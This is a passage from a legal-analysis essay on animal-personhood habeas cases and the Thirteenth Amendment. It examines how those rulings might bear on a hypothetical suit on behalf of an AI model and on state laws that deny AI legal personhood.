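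Wise's route also led to a dispute over comparisons with slavery. Judge Wilson had pointed out that courts once used habeas corpus to help enslaved people and abused women and children. The majority called this "an odious comparison with concerning implications".

### The Michigan chimpanzees

The Michigan case concerned the DeYoung Family Zoo, a private zoo in the state's Upper Peninsula. The trial judge refused the petition without a hearing, so nobody tested the experts' evidence. Three appeals judges upheld the refusal in October 2025. Ackerman (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, wrote for all three that "persons" at common law were human beings, apart from artificial persons such as corporations, and that animals were property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, as a corporation, was a "person" who could apply for the writ, but the chimpanzees were not persons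 who could benefit from it.

Ackerman thought the comparison with slavery helped the zoo. The wrong of slavery was that the law let people own persons, as the wording of the original Constitution confirmed. Freeing enslaved people therefore did not extend personhood beyond human beings. This answer is stronger than the one Miller gave PETA and weakens Wise's use of *Somerset*. Ackerman also saw no natural stopping point if intelligence were the test, and quoted the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked.

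The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Statement on Michigan Court of Appeals decision* welcomed the one point the group won, the judges' view that courts may decide the question under the common law. But Ackerman held that only the state supreme court could change the rule that captured animals are property.

On 17 July, the Michigan Supreme Court declined in one sentence to take *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, arguing that the nineteenth-century decisions Ackerman relied on were about who owns an animal, not habeas corpus. She was impressed by the evidence, which seemed to be undisputed, and retold the story of Bruno, a caged laboratory chimpanzee who had learned some sign language and signed "KEY OUT" when a researcher asked for his name. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026), filed on 6 August, asked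 the court to reconsider.

### Do rights require duties?

The argument from duties starts from a social contract, in which people give up some freedom and accept the law's duties in return for its protection. Animals cannot make that exchange, and no court can hold them to account for breaking the law, so on this view they can't claim the rights that people get from it. Ackerman quoted the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a covenant with beasts is impossible because they do not understand our speech.

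Wise replied with the orthodox theory, under which having a right *or* a duty is enough for legal personhood. New York law even lets a pet be the beneficiary of a trust without owing anything in return, though this does little to support a chimpanzee's claim to personhood. Wise also quoted the legal scholar Peter Birks's warning that being a person for one purpose does not make anyone a person for every purpose.

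Infants are a harder problem for the argument. Like adults in comas, they cannot bear duties, yet Judge Fahey observed that nobody would object to a habeas petition for a child. Welch similarly argued in Michigan that if rights depended on accepting duties, people too young or too ill to make decisions would not be persons. Welch also cited a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who wrote that no classical social contract theorist derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. John Locke, for example, thought that people had rights before there were governments.

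Richard Cupp, a Pepperdine University law professor whose work the court cited in *Lavery*, has the best-known reply. He argues that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities can have rights without being able to bear duties themselves, because they belong to a human community that can bear duties, and their families and society have strong reasons to protect them. Chimpanzees, in his view, belong to no such community. He favors stronger animal welfare laws, which place duties on people. The majority in *Breheny* reasoned similarly that animals can't take on legal duties individually or collectively.

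Cupp's reply explains why infants have rights, but it changes the test. Rights now depend on membership in a community whose typical members can bear duties, and Cupp has to justify limiting that community to humans. The change would also matter for AI, since a machine might be able to carry out duties without belonging to the human community. Cupp's justification is partly practical. If judges grant rights to clever animals because of their mental abilities, people may gradually come to judge disabled humans by their abilities too. The Nonhuman Rights Project answers that autonomy is enough for a right to liberty but not required for one, so no human would lose anything. That is logically correct, but Cupp's worry is about how attitudes would change over decades, and neither side has much evidence about that.

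### Did the slower strategy do better?

No American court has freed an animal through habeas corpus. An Argentine judge did so in 2016, ordering a chimpanzee named Cecilia moved from a zoo to a sanctuary, in a case the Nonhuman Rights Project did not bring. Jake Davis, a lawyer for the group, said in Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) that it had yet to win in any state's highest court.

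By the standard Wise applied to PETA, the Nonhuman Rights Project's defeats also did more damage than PETA's. Miller's ruling binds no other judge, but *Breheny* binds every state court in New York, the Colorado decision binds every state court in Colorado, and the Michigan appeals court's published opinion binds trial judges in that state. The group's freedom to file again was also limited, since the New York judges in 2017 wanted changed circumstances first. Ackerman noted that an old Michigan decision suggests that losing a habeas petition is final, although a later one suggests otherwise.

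The Nonhuman Rights Project could not have won the ruling it wanted without risking a binding defeat, and it got much more from the courts than PETA did. Two trial judges held full hearings. Three judges on states' highest courts dissented, and a fourth, Fahey, rejected the duties argument while voting against the petition. Judges who ruled against the animals had to defend their view of personhood at length, whereas Miller had dismissed the orcas' case in seven pages. The slower strategy therefore did more to develop the law, though it did no better at freeing animals.

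Davis said the dissents were helping the group plan its next cases. Kerr and colleagues had defended PETA's suit similarly, writing that a lost case, like a judicial dissent, can expose weak reasoning for later judges to reconsider. In July 2026 the Nonhuman Rights Project still had cases pending in Hawaii and Pennsylvania.

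## How the case is used in arguments about AI

PETA gives a 2019 law review article by R. George Wright, *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)*, as an example of how widely scholars cite the orca case, and describes the article as arguing for the constitutional rights of artificial intelligence. That description is misleading. The article cites *Tilikum* once, in a footnote suggesting that thinking about robots might also shed light on rights for animals. The footnote also lists *Naruto* and one of the Nonhuman Rights Project's chimpanzee cases, and the argument about robots does not depend on any of them.

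Wright is wary of robot rights. Wright assumes for the sake of argument that some future robot is conscious, but denies that consciousness would be enough to earn it a constitutional right. The robot would also need interests, meaning that some things really are good or bad for it and that it cares about them in a lasting way. A robot that knew its owner was about to shut it down forever might still have no claim to keep running if it had no plans and did not mind. An orca that suffers in a tank and seeks out its family comes closer to meeting this standard than a machine that only registers its surroundings.

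Wright also warns against granting rights on the basis of "thin" personhood, the kind that ships and corporations have. Rights place burdens on other people. If courts gave machines rights on such a slight basis, Wright expects that people would eventually ask why they should bear those burdens, and then ask the same about the rights of humans, whom many scientists also regard as complicated machinery. The last step is doubtful, since many people who see humans that way defend human rights without difficulty.

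### A test that orcas fail

A more ambitious argument treats the ruling as a test of capacities that orcas fail and an AI might pass. It starts from the remark in the *Slaughter-House Cases* that the word "involuntary" can apply only to human beings. Judges in 1873 had never encountered a thinking machine, so perhaps they meant abilities that only humans had at the time. If so, anything else with those abilities could claim the Thirteenth Amendment's protection.

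On this reading, a claimant must understand what it means to give up its labor and be able to do so knowingly and freely. It must also understand and accept a matching duty to work if a court orders it as punishment for a crime. A court must also be able to enforce such an order against it. Orcas probably fail the first two requirements, while an advanced AI system might meet all three.

*Tilikum* gives the capacities test little support. Judge Miller never asked what orcas understand, and the justices he quoted were distinguishing people from land. The test would also exclude infants, whom the Thirteenth Amendment plainly protects. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), which concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked without pay on a Michigan dairy farm, the Supreme Court said that a victim's mental condition helps to show whether an employer used coercion. Limited understanding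 can therefore strengthen a claim of involuntary servitude. The test might still appeal to a judge who wants to extend the amendment to some machines but not to animals.

### Writers who start elsewhere

The idea of an AI suing under the Thirteenth Amendment is older than the orca case. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum imagined an AI that claims nobody can own it, and a lawyer who takes its case against its owner. Solum considered the objections that an AI is not human, lacks something essential such as consciousness, and ought to be its maker's property. He thought none of these ruled out personhood for every possible AI. He thought there would be very good grounds for treating an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science found that the processes behind its behavior resembled those of a human mind.

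Several later writers on AI draw on the Nonhuman Rights Project's cases. In *Rights for Robots* (2021), Gellers compares animal cases from several countries, including the group's American defeats and other lawyers' victories in Argentina, Colombia and India. James Boyle also discusses the group's habeas corpus campaign in *The Line* (2024). The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who with Robert Long has argued that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration by 2030, joined other philosophers in submitting a brief supporting the chimpanzees the group represented. Those cases are more useful than *Tilikum* to a theorist of AI personhood because the judges had to explain at length what a person is.

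In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, points out that American law has denied rights to many humans and granted them to companies. Forrest concludes that personhood is a flexible and political concept, and would give an AI the benefit of the doubt if nobody could tell whether it was sentient. This is close to the opposite of the approach taken by Miller, who treated the boundary of personhood as already fixed.

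The law professor Emile Loza de Siles has invoked the Thirteenth Amendment to protect people from AI systems, rather than to protect the systems themselves. Because the victims are human, this argument avoids the question the orcas lost on, which was whether the amendment covers nonhumans. The difficulty is showing that harm done with software amounts to slavery, or to one of the lingering effects of slavery that *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* allows Congress to prohibit.

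### A lawsuit in the name of a model

Suppose a former employee of an AI company sues the company as next friend of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The complaint alleges that the company owns the model, makes it work without pay and never lets it leave.

The employee might have a close enough relationship with the model to satisfy *Naruto*, but a judge could easily extend that ruling's limits on animals' next friends to machines. Unlike an orca, the model could state in English that it wanted to sue, but a judge might give this little weight if a differently worded question led the model to state the opposite.

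The case would then turn on whether the amendment protects only humans or all legal persons. Miller's five reasons have different effects on the two readings:

| Miller's reason | If only humans qualify | If any legal person qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| An 1864 dictionary defined slavery as the subjection of one "person" to another | Blocks the claim, because "person" ordinarily meant a human being | Blocks the claim until the law makes the model a person |
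| "Involuntary" can apply only to human beings | Blocks the claim | Leaves room to argue that a model has a will |
| Only persons can be convicted of crimes | Supports the block, by suggesting whom the drafters had in mind | Blocks the claim now, but would help a model that the state could prosecute |
| Lincoln freed "persons held as slaves" | Adds weak support | Would not block a model that was a person |
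| The amendment "targets a single issue" | Blocks the claim | Remains an obstacle, because no court has applied the amendment to a nonhuman |

An AI model suing through a next friend would lose today whether Miller's ruling limits the Thirteenth Amendment to "humans" or to "persons." According to Liebman, no American court or legislature has recognized an AI system as a legal person. A new statute granting that status might be enough on the "persons" reading, but on the "humans" reading the next friend would need a higher court to reject Miller's interpretation.

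To support a Thirteenth Amendment suit on an AI model's behalf, a statute would have to make the model itself a legal person. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, and they warn that this would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights. In such a suit, however, the legal person would be the company. The model would be its manager and might still be somebody's property. Even a model with its own legal personality would have to show that, unlike a corporation, it had a will that its owner could subdue.

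A modern court could reach the "humans" reading by the reasoning that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture and applied to register the copyright. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but the judges held that the word means a human being. They relied on provisions that make little sense for a machine, such as those that base a copyright's length on the author's life and pass rights to a surviving spouse. The act also lets companies own copyrights and treats them as the authors of work their employees create, so a law can require a human creator and still give rights to other legal persons.

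*Thaler* is only a parallel to *Tilikum*. The judges in *Thaler* could draw on a long statute, which Congress can change. As Forrest observed of earlier disputes over AI and authorship, such rulings interpret a statute and do not decide the legal status of AI. The Thirteenth Amendment contains far less to guide a judge, and Congress cannot amend the Constitution on its own.

### Injury, copies, release and consent

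A lawyer for an AI model could not take for granted that the client can suffer, as the orcas' lawyers could, and a plaintiff without an injury has no standing. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, but only if they are plausible. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. A judge could reasonably find that estimate too uncertain to support a claim that a present model is suffering.

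The orcas were also easy to tell apart, but an AI plaintiff would be harder to identify. A company stores a model as a file of numbers, called its weights, and can run many copies at once, each in separate conversations. Lawyers would have to decide whether the plaintiff is the file, which does nothing until somebody runs it, or a single conversation, which may end before the company answers the complaint. Copies given different prompts might also make conflicting requests, with one asking for freedom and another for more work.

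Wright sees the same difficulty with voting rights. A robot with a vote could make millions of copies of itself, and it is unclear whether they should all have votes, or whether it would matter that their experiences had made them different. Hoel and Aguirre think the "swarm-like" nature of leading AI systems counts against personhood altogether, because a person is a single subject whose experience continues over time. Courts could handle part of the problem, since one plaintiff can already sue on behalf of a large group, but a court must still be able to tell the group's members apart.

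Release is harder to define for a model than for an orca. A model has no natural habitat to return to and must run on somebody's computers. If the company published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could put the model to work, which might give it thousands of masters instead of one. Shutting the model down would end its service but might also end the plaintiff's existence. A guardian like the one PETA wanted for the orcas could run the model and let it decline tasks, but the next friend would have to explain why that counted as freedom and who should pay for it. Without a workable form of release, the model might also lack standing.

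Consent raises the most difficult problem. The orcas had all lived in the sea before they were trained to perform, but a model has no life before training. The training that makes it able to work also shapes whatever it wants, so it may want to do exactly what the company asks. In *Kozminski*, the Supreme Court limited involuntary servitude to work compelled by physical force, legal coercion or threats of either, which does not obviously cover a model that gladly answers questions.

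Wright's discussion of autonomy suggests a reply. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that acting on appetite alone is slavery and that liberty is obeying a law one has given oneself. Wright compares a robot's programming to appetite, so a robot that could never act against its programming would not be free, however content it seemed. This is a serious philosophical point, but in court it would apply too broadly. People do not choose their upbringing either, and judges do not treat every worker raised to love work as a slave.

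The next friend would have a stronger argument by relying on the word "slavery". Slavery depends on ownership, so a slave who is content is still a slave. The AI model's wishes would then matter less, but the argument works only if what the company owns is a person, and PETA could not establish that for the orcas.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some state legislatures have acted before any such lawsuit. In 2022 Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute, a law that forbids recognizing animals, nature, AI or objects as legal persons. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had to replace the first draft, which denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" and so might have covered humans and corporations. The final version specifies "nonhuman animals" and preserves legal personhood for companies that already had it.

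Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops courts, agencies and the legislature from recognizing anything in eleven categories, from AI to weather, as a person. It denies them both the rights of an individual and those of an artificial person such as a company. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told a committee that the bill "identifies personhood as a human being. And that's it." Like Miller, he treated "person" and "human" as the same thing, although corporations are legal persons in Utah.

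AI was a minor concern in both debates. Nichols said that farmers had raised the issue because they feared rights for livestock, and Brooks complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. Nichols's main example about machines was a planned robot brothel in Houston, where she said the robots were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and the city banned the business. Liebman also objects that the laws deny personhood to nonhumans but keep it for corporations, which are nonhuman too. The criticism of the evidence is convincing, but the inconsistency is less serious. Under the orthodox theory, the law may grant or refuse rights to anything, so a state can distinguish companies from AI if it has a good reason.

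Sponsors of later bills have offered a better reason, which is that a company should not be able to blame its software for harm:

- Tennessee passed a law in April 2026. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, summarizes it as excluding AI, software and machines from the word "person" in the state code. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors also cited attempts to run chatbots for public office.
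- In Oklahoma, a similar bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports.
- Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid marriage to them. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), its sponsor wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defense.
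- A Missouri bill would stop AI from owning property or managing a company. It would also declare AI incapable of bearing fault, as Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, explains.
- In September 2026 a Kentucky Democrat, Representative Adrielle Camuel, proposed a bill to keep AI from being a person or a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The Idaho and Utah votes had split largely along party lines, with Republicans in favor.

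Counts of state laws prohibiting AI personhood vary. Hoel and Aguirre say at least four states have them, and The Regulatory Review includes North Dakota among the states that have acted. Liebman shows, however, that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill and left only a general definition of "person".

Legislators could address the concern about liability by making companies responsible for their AI systems, without declaring that no machine will ever be conscious. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the laws and bills it surveyed has an expiry date or provides for scientific review, and suggests that legislators reconsider them after ten years. That would keep the liability rule while leaving room for new evidence.

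None of these statutes can settle what the Thirteenth Amendment means, because the US Constitution overrides state law and a state cannot narrow a federal right by redefining a word. Otherwise a Southern legislature could have escaped the amendment in 1866 by declaring that freed people were not persons. A federal judge in Utah hearing the model's lawsuit would not have to accept the state's definition. If the amendment protects legal persons, the judge might still consult state law, because states create corporations and federal courts usually accept a state's decision about whether a company exists.

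The statutes have more force in state courts, where they obstruct the route the Nonhuman Rights Project chose for animals. A Utah judge convinced that a model deserved habeas corpus could not recognize it as a person under the common law unless the statute was invalid. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers under the state constitution. Liebman reports that a trial judge dismissed the challenge that May, ruling that the court could not decide the dispute.
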